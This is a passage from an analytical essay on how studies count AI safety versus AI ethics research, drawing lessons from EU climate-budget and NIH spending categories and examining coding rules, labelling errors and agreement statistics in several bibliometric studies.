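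The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) disputes this. The auditors applied the same three weights to the largest programmes but chose among them using scientific studies and earlier audits. They concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion and the true share was about 13%. More than 80% of the overstatement was in agriculture. The auditors describe their figures as indicative because they also had to choose weights, but the gap is too large for a few disputed choices to explain.

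The Commission gave railway projects a climate weight of 100% in the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund, but 40% to similar projects paid for by regional development funds. Trains are efficient, but building a railway causes emissions that can take decades to offset. The auditors preferred 40%, which cut the climate contribution of rail in the Facility from €15.3 billion to €6.1 billion.

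The Commission had also retroactively applied the weights from the following budget period's rules to that fund. This raised the fund's climate contribution for 2014 to 2020 from €11 billion to €21 billion, though the projects were the same. Without that €10 billion, the total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2% of the budget, and the Commission would have missed its 20% target.

Small weights can also produce large errors when applied to large sums. The Commission counted 8% of one large part of EU farm payments as climate spending because farmers who receive the payments have to follow some rules on soil and land management. It got the 8% by applying the 40% weight to a fifth of the money, a stand-in for the penalty for breaking the rules. The result was €17.5 billion in reported climate spending. The auditors thought the real contribution was negligible, partly because farmers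 who broke the rules often got only a warning.

The three weights also can't record harm. The Commission gave a 40% weight to a programme for village services, but of the 17 projects the auditors sampled from it, ten were for local roads, which they judged bad for the climate, and only two had any link to climate action. The French government's method can record harm because it scores spending from −1 to 3 on several environmental measures. The government also reports 0.9% of its budget as "mixed" instead of forcing it into a favourable or unfavourable class. An equivalent for AI research would have to record, for instance, that a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests also works worse for speakers of some dialects.

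Most of the Commission's reporting also combined mitigation and adaptation in one climate figure, so readers couldn't calculate the share for each. Broad counts of "AI safety" papers likewise don't separate present-harm from catastrophic-risk work.

For the 2028 to 2034 budget, the Commission has proposed a single list of weights for every kind of spending across all programmes, which should stop similar railways from getting different weights. However, a wrong weight on the list would affect every programme that uses it. The European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) warns that the EU could still overstate its contribution, because the calculation would use estimates instead of actual spending and because the auditors consider some of the proposed weights incorrect. They also consider many spending categories so vague that completely different measures could fit into the same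 one.

### Overlapping categories in US health research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses double counting in its annual report of spending on 332 diseases, conditions and research areas. A program searches each project's text for scientific terms that experts have chosen for each category, and the project's full cost counts in every category it fits. In NIH's hypothetical example, a project called "Depression in older men with diabetes" could count in full under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. Leaving it out of any of them would make that category's list incomplete.

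Some parts of NIH used to divide projects by share. *Reasons Funding Levels Might Change*, a 2009 NIH page, explains why they stopped. A proposal's description of its scientific aims doesn't show how much the researchers spend on each, so any division without detailed accounts is guesswork. The page gives the example of a hypothetical study of how the face and skull develop, which has two aims involving stem cells and one involving a biotechnology. Under the old method, an institute might have counted the study as 100% genetics, 66% stem cell research and 33% biotechnology. Under the new one, it counts as 100% genetics, 100% stem cell research and 0% biotechnology.

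The zero comes from another part of the rule, under which projects only slightly related to a category don't count in it at all. So the agency still judges shares, but only crudely, by deciding whether the link is strong enough. Double counting favors neither side only if the same papers qualify for both, so this cut-off could reverse the order in the invented example of AI papers. If all 100 dual-purpose papers were close enough to catastrophic risk to count there, but only 65 were close enough to present harm, catastrophic-risk work would lead by 160 to 155.

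Large NIH grants often consist of several subprojects, each with its own budget, and NIH divides the money by classifying each subproject separately. This suggests that anyone counting AI grants could sensibly use actual budget lines first and debate shares only for the remaining money.

Health research also has an equivalent of general interpretability work. NIH notes that studies of the blood-brain barrier, which controls what passes from the blood into the brain, bear on drug delivery, cancer and infections, but may not appear in every category that later draws on them. It also cites research on the bacterium *E. coli* that unexpectedly proved useful in treating breast cancer. The breast cancer total probably left that research out, because NIH sorts projects by what the researchers proposed to do. Double counting therefore captures only the overlaps that are evident from a project's proposal.

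The categories work well for estimating how much research there is on a topic such as diabetes, but they don't show how the agency divides its budget. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) warns that the amounts do not add up to 100% of the research NIH funds, and that NIH doesn't budget by category. Some projects fall into several categories and others into none. Some categories also contain others, as cancer contains breast cancer. An advocate who compared the depression total with the diabetes total would unknowingly count the study of older men in both.

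But readers can remove the overlap, because NIH publishes a list of the projects in each category, with each project's cost and identification number. They can download two lists, match the identification numbers and add up the costs of the projects that appear on both.

### What a study must publish

A study should report at least three numbers: the amount of clearly catastrophic-risk work (C), clearly present-harm work (P) and dual-purpose work (D). Readers can then try any split of D and calculate the break-even share, at which the two sides are equal. Roytburg and Miller's separate count of mixed papers meets this standard. A study that covers several years or conferences should report the three numbers for each, because the break-even share may differ between them.

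A study that counts mixed papers on both sides can publish its two totals along with the number of distinct papers that fit at least one side. Readers need all three numbers to work out the overlap. In the invented example, totals of 160 and 190 from 250 distinct papers imply an overlap of 160 + 190 − 250 = 100, which leaves 60 papers that fit only the first side and 90 that fit only the second.

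Single-label totals are harder to correct. If a study reports 130 papers for catastrophic risk and 120 for present harm, anywhere from none to all 250 could be dual-purpose. The coders would need to record every label that fits each paper, and the study would need to publish how many papers have each combination. Two categories allow only three combinations, but four allow 15, so a full list of papers and their labels is more practical than a table. Readers who think the coders put too many papers in both categories can also use the list to reclassify them.

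A study should publish its full coding rule, including how it breaks ties and its cut-off for counting a second purpose. A study of funding should also report the amount of each grant with its labels. Without the amounts, readers have to use an unweighted average share, which can show the wrong category receiving more money. Researchers who choose a share themselves should explain why and show the result across a plausible range of shares.

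Authors who change their method should recalculate some of their old figures. When NIH replaced its old system, it published the 2007 totals under both methods. It changed its accounting again for 2025 to reduce double counting across some sources of funding, and NIH (2026) warns that some of the apparent falls in spending come from the new method. The agency recalculated the two previous years for every category that the change affected by 2% or more, so that readers can tell a cut in funding from a change in method.

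## Two classifications of the same conference papers

Roytburg and Miller classified conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and ended up with 6,442. Silva and Oduro covered the same years and many of the same conferences, and ended up with 6,408. But Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Silva and Oduro also applied their own scheme to thousands of papers from the earlier study, so much of the difference can be traced to particular choices.

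### Labels from keywords

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, so they needed a label for every paper and every author. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference series: four on machine learning or AI in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics or trustworthy machine learning. They included workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials from the proceedings. They left out preprints, which authors post online before peer review, partly because the same work often appears again at a conference.

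They then took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. Many of these had little to do with either field, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

The filter kept 602 of the 613 matching papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but only 2,156 of the 6,174 matching papers on language processing. One likely reason is that "hate speech" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list and are also ordinary subjects of language research. A paper can present a better hate-speech detector without studying any harm that AI causes, and the model was instructed to reject papers that only apply AI to an ethical problem outside AI.

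The model also had to say whether each paper it accepted was about safety or ethics, but the published labels come from the keywords. If an abstract matches s safety keywords and e ethics keywords, its score is

s / (s + e)

A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An abstract that matches "interpretability", "gender bias" and "AI fairness" scores 1/3, so it is mixed. An abstract that matches only "interpretability" scores 1.

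The mixed group therefore consists of papers that use both vocabularies, so its size is a poor guide to how much work is dual-purpose. A paper on a general interpretability method counts as pure safety unless its abstract contains an ethics term. Conversely, a paper on regulating AI to prevent loss of control would probably count as mixed even if it had nothing to do with present harm, because "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so the phrase "AI transparency" alone might make a paper mixed, depending on how the search treated overlapping terms.

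The safety keywords also include "explainability", so a paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could count as pure safety if it used no word from the ethics list.

### Papers favour ethics and authors favour safety

With 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, the break-even share from the formula given earlier is

1/2 + (2,959 − 2,874) / (2 × 609) = 0.57

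If 347 of the mixed papers are counted as safety, each side has 3,221 papers, and one more would put safety ahead. The same calculation works for authors, whom Roytburg and Miller labelled by combining the scores of their papers.

| What is counted | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Mixed items safety needs to take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 348 (57%) |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 712 (19%) |
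| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 1,050 (45%) |

Splitting the mixed papers and authors evenly between the two sides gives ethics 85 more papers and safety 2,370 more authors. Most of safety's lead in authors comes from people with only one paper in the data, of whom safety has 8,401 and ethics 6,261. Safety papers may also have longer author lists, but the study doesn't report their length for each side.

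A coder could divide each mixed paper according to its score, which would give 1/3 of a paper to safety in the example above. That rule would be consistent, and anyone could apply it because Roytburg and Miller released their data with the conference version of the study. But it would still measure vocabulary, and an abstract that uses three different words for fairness and one for interpretability isn't necessarily three-quarters about ethics and one-quarter about safety.

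"Mixed" also means something different for authors than for papers. A researcher who wrote one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper is a mixed author, although neither paper is mixed. The more papers someone writes, the more likely this becomes, which is probably why 51% of authors with at least two papers are mixed, compared with 9.5% of papers.

### The finding that collaboration stays within each side

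The study's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between researchers with the same label. Roytburg and Miller counted any two researchers who had written a paper together as one collaboration, and included only researchers with at least two papers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the share was significantly lower.

The result doesn't seem to count mixed authors as a separate group. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with their own side. For every 100 links between the sides, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a side. This matches the study's figure exactly if every link counted is within safety, within ethics or between the two. The same is true of the corresponding figures for papers. So Roytburg and Miller appear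 to have either left out the mixed authors, who are half of the people in this part of the study, or put each of them on one side. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't show how often specialists work with people who do both.

Their other evidence for a divide is weaker. By following co-authors of co-authors for up to five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned labels at random. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. On this measure, ethics researchers are less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which suggests that their field is loosely connected as well as separate.

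Roytburg and Miller's 2026 conference version keeps the main counts from the 2025 preprint and adds yearly totals, which rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then fall to 1,275 in 2025. The total falls because the data don't include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Those two conferences supplied 43% of Silva and Oduro's papers for 2025, when safety was well ahead of ethics at machine-learning and language conferences. Adding them would probably put safety ahead of ethics in Roytburg and Miller's count, even if the existing labels stayed the same.

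### Labels from definitions

Silva and Oduro collected fewer papers, 69,290, although they did include NeurIPS and ICML for 2025. They kept only the main track of each conference, leaving out workshops, demonstrations, datasets and benchmarks tracks, and "Findings" papers, a second tier of publication at language-processing conferences. These exclusions may affect dual-purpose work in particular, because researchers often publish new tests of AI models in the datasets and benchmarks tracks. Machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the collection, language-processing conferences 21.1% and ethics conferences 2.5%.

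A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek assigned each paper to one of the four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because they could remove a wrongly included paper later but would lose a wrongly excluded one. This step produced 5,202 ethics candidates and 3,172 safety candidates. A second version of the model, with much longer instructions, then rated how central ethics or safety was to each candidate. Papers in which it was only a side note dropped out.

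That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The second step removed 31% of the safety candidates and 19% of the ethics candidates, so the model classified a larger share of the safety candidates as mentioning their supposed concern only in passing.

The two studies assign several kinds of dual-purpose work differently.

| Kind of work | Under the keyword lists | Under the four classes |
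|---|---|---|
| Social bias in language models | Ethics | Ethics, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models |
| Methods that protect personal data in training | Ethics | Ethics |
| Attacks that extract training data from a language model | Ethics, safety or mixed, depending on the wording | Safety |
| How models represent things or reason | Safety | Safety, even for toy models |
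| Explanations for people affected by a decision | Safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the wording | Ethics |
| Robustness of narrow vision models | Safety | Reliability |
| Robustness of language models and agents | Safety | Safety |

Silva and Oduro created the reliability class because safety and ethics researchers both claim the work in it. Older technical agendas count robustness as safety, and explaining decisions to the people they affect is an ethics concern. They also wanted to avoid counting every general improvement in reliability as progress on safety. They acknowledge how much depends on this choice. One of their headings is "Definitions are a Design Choice", and they point out that the language model applies their definition of safety rather than learning one from the papers.

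Excluding work from both totals skews the comparison if most of that work would otherwise have counted toward one side. The paper doesn't report the size of the reliability class for the whole collection, so readers can't calculate a break-even share for the main totals from the paper alone.

### The argument about racial harm

Silva and Oduro counted papers to test a claim about whose harm the field regards as catastrophic. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. If safety researchers share that assumption, they will see a threat to everyone, including that man, as a catastrophe, and harm to Black people as bias. Silva and Oduro argue that severity can't explain the distinction, since anti-Black racism justified slavery and colonialism and still kills people.

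They also point to the frameworks in which AI companies say which risks will make them act. These concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no trigger for discrimination. But Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination on a large scale, and the framework of the language-model developer Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Companies can therefore choose to treat discrimination as a safety risk.

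To test the argument on research papers, they made predictions and stated which results would contradict them. One prediction was that research on racial harm would not spread to the machine-learning and language conferences along with safety research. Of the 254 papers they found that focus on race, about 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which supply only 2.5% of the collection. Three of the 254 described the racial harm in safety terms. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

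Silva and Oduro's coding rule produces part of this result, because it classifies most research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels: where race-focused papers appear, the vocabulary those papers use, and how often safety papers mention race. Place of publication is clearly independent. How often safety papers mention race is not, because the coding rule determines which papers are classed as safety. Vocabulary is partly independent. The model recorded it separately from the class, but the model's instructions included the paper's existing class, which could have influenced its answer.

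The strongest finding is therefore that people who study racial harm and people who study safety mostly publish at different conferences. It doesn't show why. A researcher might, for example, send a paper on racial bias to an ethics conference because its reviewers know the subject.

Accepting the argument would also change the totals, perhaps not in the way Silva and Oduro would like. If a coder moved every race-focused ethics paper to the catastrophic-risk side, ethics would still lead safety over the six years, 3,974 papers to 2,434. But in 2025, moving that year's 69 race-focused ethics papers would increase safety's lead from 69 papers to 207. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that catastrophic-risk work had grown at the expense of present-harm work, although the papers were the same.

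### The same 4,317 papers under both schemes

Silva and Oduro matched their papers with Roytburg and Miller's by title, year and conference. They found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that the earlier study had included from conferences in both collections. The comparison uses the earlier study's categories of ethics, safety and explainability instead of its pure and mixed labels, so it doesn't show how Silva and Oduro classified the 609 mixed papers. It uses Silva and Oduro's classes from the first step, before they removed papers with only a passing concern.

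They published the result as percentages. The numbers of papers below are calculated from those percentages and can be off by a few because of rounding.

| Category in the keyword study | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 1,696 | 98 | 94 | 201 |
| Safety | 1,882 | 181 | 514 | 583 | 604 |
| Explainability | 344 | 63 | 66 | 153 | 62 |
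| All | 4,317 | 1,940 | 678 | 831 | 867 |

Under the earlier scheme, whether ethics or safety has more papers depends on how the 344 explainability papers are counted. Without them, ethics leads by 209. Silva and Oduro report that the earlier study merges explainability with safety, which gives safety 2,226 papers and a lead of 135. If the explainability papers were divided between the two, safety would need 277 of them, or about 80%, to lead. The four-class scheme does not support such an uneven split. It assigns 63 to ethics, 66 to safety, and most of the rest to reliability.

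The four-class scheme puts 1,940 papers in ethics and 678 in safety. The gap of 1,262 is larger than the whole reliability class, so ethics would still lead however that class were divided. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety can add reliability to it, which brings safety to 1,509 papers, still 431 fewer than ethics.

Reliability therefore explains only part of the difference between the schemes. The rest comes mainly from the 604 papers that the earlier study counted as safety and Silva and Oduro consider general machine learning. They say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which trains a system to avoid actions that its data barely cover. This objection is fair if safety means preventing catastrophe, but under the wide sense, which covers any harm from AI, training a robot to avoid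 untested actions might well qualify.

Only about 279 papers, or 6%, are classified as ethics in one scheme and safety in the other. About 1,482 papers, or 34%, are ethics or safety in the earlier study and neither in the later one, and four-fifths of those came from the earlier safety category. The studies therefore disagree mostly about where the field of AI safety ends, and much less about whether a given paper is safety or ethics. A study that had two careful people sort every paper into one of the two categories would miss this, because they could agree nearly every time even if hundreds of the papers belonged in neither.

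The match also includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept, so it shows which papers the four-class scheme would remove from their collection but not which it would add. Silva and Oduro's first step found 8,374 ethics and safety candidates, and only about 2,618 of them are among the matched papers. Many of the others come from the 2025 conferences that the earlier study did not cover. Some may be papers that matched none of its 216 keywords or that its filter rejected.

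### Sorting by conference and laboratory instead

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, avoided sorting ethics from safety paper by paper. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT since 2018. For safety, they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

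This near tie doesn't show that the fields are equally large. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh were comparing what the two fields study, and the size of their safety collection depends on how many laboratories they included. Their ethics collection also leaves out much of the field. Silva and Oduro found that 65.8% of ethics papers, or about 2,780, appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, and none of those would be in the ethics collection. They also found 63 safety papers at the three ethics conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count any of those from AIES or FAccT as ethics.

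A collection assembled this way suits the researchers' purpose because it shows what concerns people who publish in recognised ethics and safety outlets. The researchers found that both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The same collection is a poor basis for deciding which side has more papers.

### The 2025 crossover

Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety passed ethics, which had 1,213. The growth in safety is much too large for a few disputed labels to explain, but disputed labels could account for its 69-paper lead over ethics.

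Papers about how models work, classified as "interpretability and understanding," made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025, or about 417. Privacy papers make up about 22% of ethics papers, or about 267 in 2025. The table shows what happens to the crossover if a coder moves these groups or changes the set of conferences.

| Treatment of the 2025 papers | Safety | Ethics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,282 | 1,213 | Safety leads by 69 |
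| Ethics conferences left out | 1,255 | 836 | Safety leads by 419 |
| Interpretability group left out | 865 | 1,213 | Ethics leads by 348 |
| Privacy left out | 1,282 | 946 | Safety leads by 336 |
| Interpretability group and privacy left out | 865 | 946 | Ethics leads by 81 |
| Race-focused ethics papers moved to safety | 1,351 | 1,144 | Safety leads by 207 |

Leaving out the 417 interpretability papers puts ethics ahead of safety. If a coder instead treated them as dual-purpose and divided the credit for them between safety and ethics, safety would lead only if it received about 92% of the credit. Silva and Oduro put general interpretability in the safety class and methods for explaining the outputs of narrow or deployed models in the reliability class, but it is hard to tell from some abstracts which class applies. If the language model had put even 70 of the 417 papers, or about one in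 six, in reliability, ethics would have stayed ahead.

There are two reasons to leave these papers in the safety class. Interpretability is part of most safety research agendas, and in the second step the model rated safety as at least as important as the papers' other goals, although that rating is the least reliable label in the study. But much of this work could serve either agenda, and few of the abstracts mention any harm to people. A reader who wants to know how much research is aimed at preventing catastrophe should probably not count all 417.

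A consistent coder might then ask whether privacy belongs with ethics. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, and many of these are mathematical, such as work on training a model without revealing anything about individual records. These methods are as general as interpretability. But loss of privacy is a harm that AI systems already cause, and the definition of the ethics class includes it, whereas an interpretability paper doesn't have to address any particular harm. That is a good reason to move interpretability and leave privacy where it is, which puts ethics ahead by 348 papers.

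The order is less clear at the machine-learning and language conferences, where safety leads by 1,255 papers to 836. Nearly all safety papers appear at these conferences, so leaving out the interpretability group would remove between 390 and 417 of the 1,255. Safety would still lead, but by no more than about 30 papers.

The content of safety research also changed as it grew. Papers about how models work made up 55.9% of the safety class in 2020 but a far smaller share in 2025. Work on attacking and constraining models, such as red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theory of how advanced AI agents might reason and make decisions, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are rough because they come from only 34 papers. Still, most of the papers that made the safety class larger than the ethics class are probably about making chatbots refuse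 harmful requests or getting around their refusals, which helps against ordinary misuse as well as catastrophe.

### Twenty-eight papers on the most extreme risks

Under the narrowest reading of catastrophic-risk work, there is no crossover. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (limiting what a model could do if it worked against its developers), and one on biological risk. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety class. Silva and Oduro call them the field's research on catastrophic risk and conclude that the dangers on which the field bases its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

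The number is a useful minimum, but it understates how much of the safety class is concerned with catastrophic risk. Each paper counts under one main subdomain, so a paper that looks for signs of deception inside a model could be among the 761 interpretability papers. Several other subdomains exist largely because of worries about advanced AI. They contain 113 papers on scalable oversight, 37 on agent foundations, and three on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Adding these gives 181 papers, more than six times the original number but only 8% of the safety class.

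Conference proceedings are also a poor place to look for this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that people often discuss the latest safety research in preprints and blog posts. AI companies and government institutes also publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports. The 28 papers are good evidence that the main tracks of the ten conferences contain little research on these subjects, but they don't tell us much about how much of it exists overall.

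Comparing 28 with 4,226 ethics papers gives a ratio of about 150 to 1, but the first count uses a strict test and the second a generous one. The ethics total includes work on fairness and privacy methods that may never have been used in a real decision about anyone. A stricter count of present-harm work might include only ethics papers with evidence from AI systems in use. Silva and Oduro found such evidence in 4.8% of ethics papers, or about 203. That lowers the ratio to about 7 to 1, although the two tests are still not equivalent, because one is based on a paper's subject and the other on its evidence.

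## Labelling errors and the size of the gap

A count of papers can be wrong even if everyone accepts its definitions. For example, a language model might mislabel a paper as ethics because the paper uses the word "bias" in its statistical sense. Moving interpretability out of the safety class, by contrast, is a change of definition. Most of the reversals in the 2025 comparison came from such changes, but safety's lead that year was only 69 papers, so labelling mistakes might also be enough to remove it.

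### Agreement between two models

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, Gemma 4, repeat both steps of their classification on samples of several hundred papers, using the same instructions as the study's own model. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as an ethics or safety candidate for 98% of papers. They agreed on whether ethics or safety was central enough for a candidate to stay in the count for 85% of candidates.

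Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions it actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if the labellers agree just as often. Suppose two labellers agree on 85 of 100 papers. If each calls half of the papers "central", chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.70. If each calls 90% of them "central", chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.17.

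Silva and Oduro's kappa is 0.89 for keeping or dropping a paper and 0.46 for whether the concern is central. The second figure is low partly because the study's model judged 77% of candidates to be central. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to a dominant label, is 0.79 for centrality. Both measures are based on the same disagreements, which affect 15% of the candidates.

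The published figures also indicate which way the models disagreed. Agreement of 85% with a kappa of 0.46 implies chance agreement of about 72%. Since the study model judged 77% of candidates to be central, the second model must have judged about 91% to be central. So nearly all the disputed papers, roughly 1,250 of the 8,374 candidates, are ones that the study removed and the second model would have kept.

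### Who was right when the models disagreed

One of the two authors read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed about a label that mattered to the findings, and made 131 judgments.

| Label | Disagreements | Author agreed with the study | Author agreed with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Concern is central | 34 | 29 | 5 |
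| Mentions harm to people | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| Three labels about race | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| All | 131 | 96 | 35 |

The overall result, 96 of 131 (73%), is a poor guide to the totals for ethics and safety, because only the first two labels affect them. The author agreed with the second model more often than with the study about which papers to keep or drop.

All 18 of the study's errors on that label were papers it should have dropped, such as work on statistical bias or on the security of narrow models. Silva and Oduro expected this, since they had told the model to keep doubtful papers and planned to remove them in the second step. But the second step takes the class as given and rates only how central the concern is. A paper on the security of a narrow model could pass because security is its main goal. Silva and Oduro don't report how many of the 18 the second step removed.

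The sample for the first step contained 100 papers from each of the four classes, so it included 200 that the study kept. Eighteen mistakes among those 200 is an error rate of 9%, and the true rate could be higher because the author didn't check papers on which the two models agreed. Both models might misread the same abstract, especially since they had the same instructions.

The second step makes errors in the other direction. If the 5 errors the author found in 34 cases are typical of the roughly 1,250 disputed candidates, the study decided about 185 of them wrongly, mostly by removing papers that belonged in the count. This estimate is very rough because it depends on five papers.

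### Can errors of this size reverse the order in 2025?

If the second step caught none of the wrongly kept papers, and 9% of the papers counted for 2025 don't belong, the order of the classes depends on how the errors are divided between them.

| Wrong papers per 100 kept | Safety in 2025 | Ethics in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 safety, 9 ethics | 1,167 | 1,104 | Safety leads by 63 |
| 12 safety, 6 ethics | 1,128 | 1,140 | Ethics leads by 12 |
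| 6 safety, 12 ethics | 1,205 | 1,067 | Safety leads by 138 |

All three rows are consistent with 18 errors in 200 papers, and Silva and Oduro don't say how the 18 were divided. Their second step removed a larger share of the safety candidates than of the ethics candidates. This suggests that the first step let in more doubtful safety papers, but also that the second step removed many of them.

The labels might also change if the same model labelled the papers again. Silva and Oduro used a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. None of their checks repeats the labelling with the same model. Random changes would mostly cancel out over thousands of papers, but a lead of 69 is small enough that the changes left over could affect it.

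Labelling errors could account for the 69-paper lead, so it is best read as a tie. They can't explain the growth of safety since 2020 or ethics' lead over the six years, and they are unlikely to explain safety's lead of 419 papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. To remove that lead, a third of the safety papers there would have to be mislabelled, and none of the ethics papers.

### Why a rare category attracts false labels

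A small error rate can do a lot of damage when a category is rare, because the errors come from a much larger group of papers outside it. Two rates describe a classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of true safety papers that it labels as safety, and its specificity is the share of other papers that it correctly leaves out. The share of papers it labels as safety is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

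and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this correction when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test.

If a classifier labels 5% of papers as safety, with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. In a collection of 10,000 papers, 341 would be safety papers, and the classifier would correctly label 307 of them. It would also wrongly label 2% of the other 9,659, or 193 papers, as safety. Almost two in five of the 500 papers labelled as safety would be mislabelled, even though the classifier is right about nearly 98% of all papers.

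Specificity matters much more than sensitivity here. Raising specificity from 98% to 99% increases the estimated true share from 3.4% to 4.5%, while lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% increases it only from 3.4% to 3.8%. At a specificity of 95%, the true share could be zero.

The ten conferences accepted about 20,000 papers in 2025, so safety's lead is about 0.3% of them. The lead would disappear if the specificity were 99.3% for the safety label and 99.7% for the ethics label, with equal sensitivity. A sample of a few hundred papers is too small to measure that difference, since one mistake in 200 is half a percentage point.

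False labels also make growth look slower than it is if the error rate stays constant. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.3% of papers as safety every year, about 20 of the 34 papers labelled as safety in 2020 would be mistakes, compared with about 56 of the 1,282 in 2025. The true share of safety papers would then have grown considerably more than the 13-fold that Silva and Oduro report.

### Checks on the other classifiers

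ETO used simple rules, called labelling functions, to give articles provisional labels. It kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule flagged in a staff-marked set were about safety. The final classifier did about as well. ETO reports separately in its *Documentation* that staff judged about 27% of the articles the classifier flagged in the test not to be about safety.

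If that rate held for the whole collection, removing the mistakes would lower the share of AI research that ETO labelled as safety from 2% to about 1.5%. But the classifier also misses some safety articles. If it missed 10% of them, the true share would be about 1.6%, and if it missed half, about 2.9%. The test may also have overstated the classifier's precision, because staff had gathered articles that might be about safety. Precision falls when safety articles are rarer, as they probably are in AI research as a whole. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

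People who apply ETO's definition don't always agree either. ETO's two sets of human labels matched for 75% of articles. Kappa would be 0.50 if each labeller marked half of the articles as relevant, and 0.40 if each marked 30%. Both values are lower than one would want for labels that a model is supposed to copy.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, with 75 each on safety, ethics and neither. The lists found 68 of the safety papers (91%) and 60 of the ethics papers (80%). The rates for the whole collection are probably lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

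The false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why the study added a language model as a second filter. These rates can't apply to the whole collection, since only 11.6% of the 102,329 papers matched any keyword. One possible explanation is that many of the false positives were ethics papers with safety keywords, or the reverse. Such papers would be a more serious problem for the study than unrelated ones, because the language model would not remove them and the final labels depend on how many keywords of each kind a paper contains.

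If the keyword lists found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers throughout, the true totals would be about 3,170 safety papers and 3,700 ethics papers, and ethics' lead would grow from 85 to about 530. Safety would then need 93% of the 609 mixed papers to take the lead, instead of 57%. But these rates come from only 75 papers in each group, so the true rates could easily be equal.

The check on the language model was more encouraging. Two people reviewed 120 of its decisions on papers from three conferences and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.925). Their rates of agreement with the model were 0.91 and 0.94. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the test couldn't find papers that the keyword lists had missed. It also checked only whether a paper belonged in the study, not whether it was correctly labelled as safety, ethics or mixed, and the comparison depends on those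 labels.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the post that presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, gives no accuracy or agreement figure for its classifications. The tracker's makers revised their instructions to the language model until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, and they invite corrections. Readers can check any paper they know, but they are more likely to look at the papers on the list than at the thousands the model left out. The makers also say that language models are poor at judging how relevant a paper is to existential risk, and that people sometimes disagree about it.

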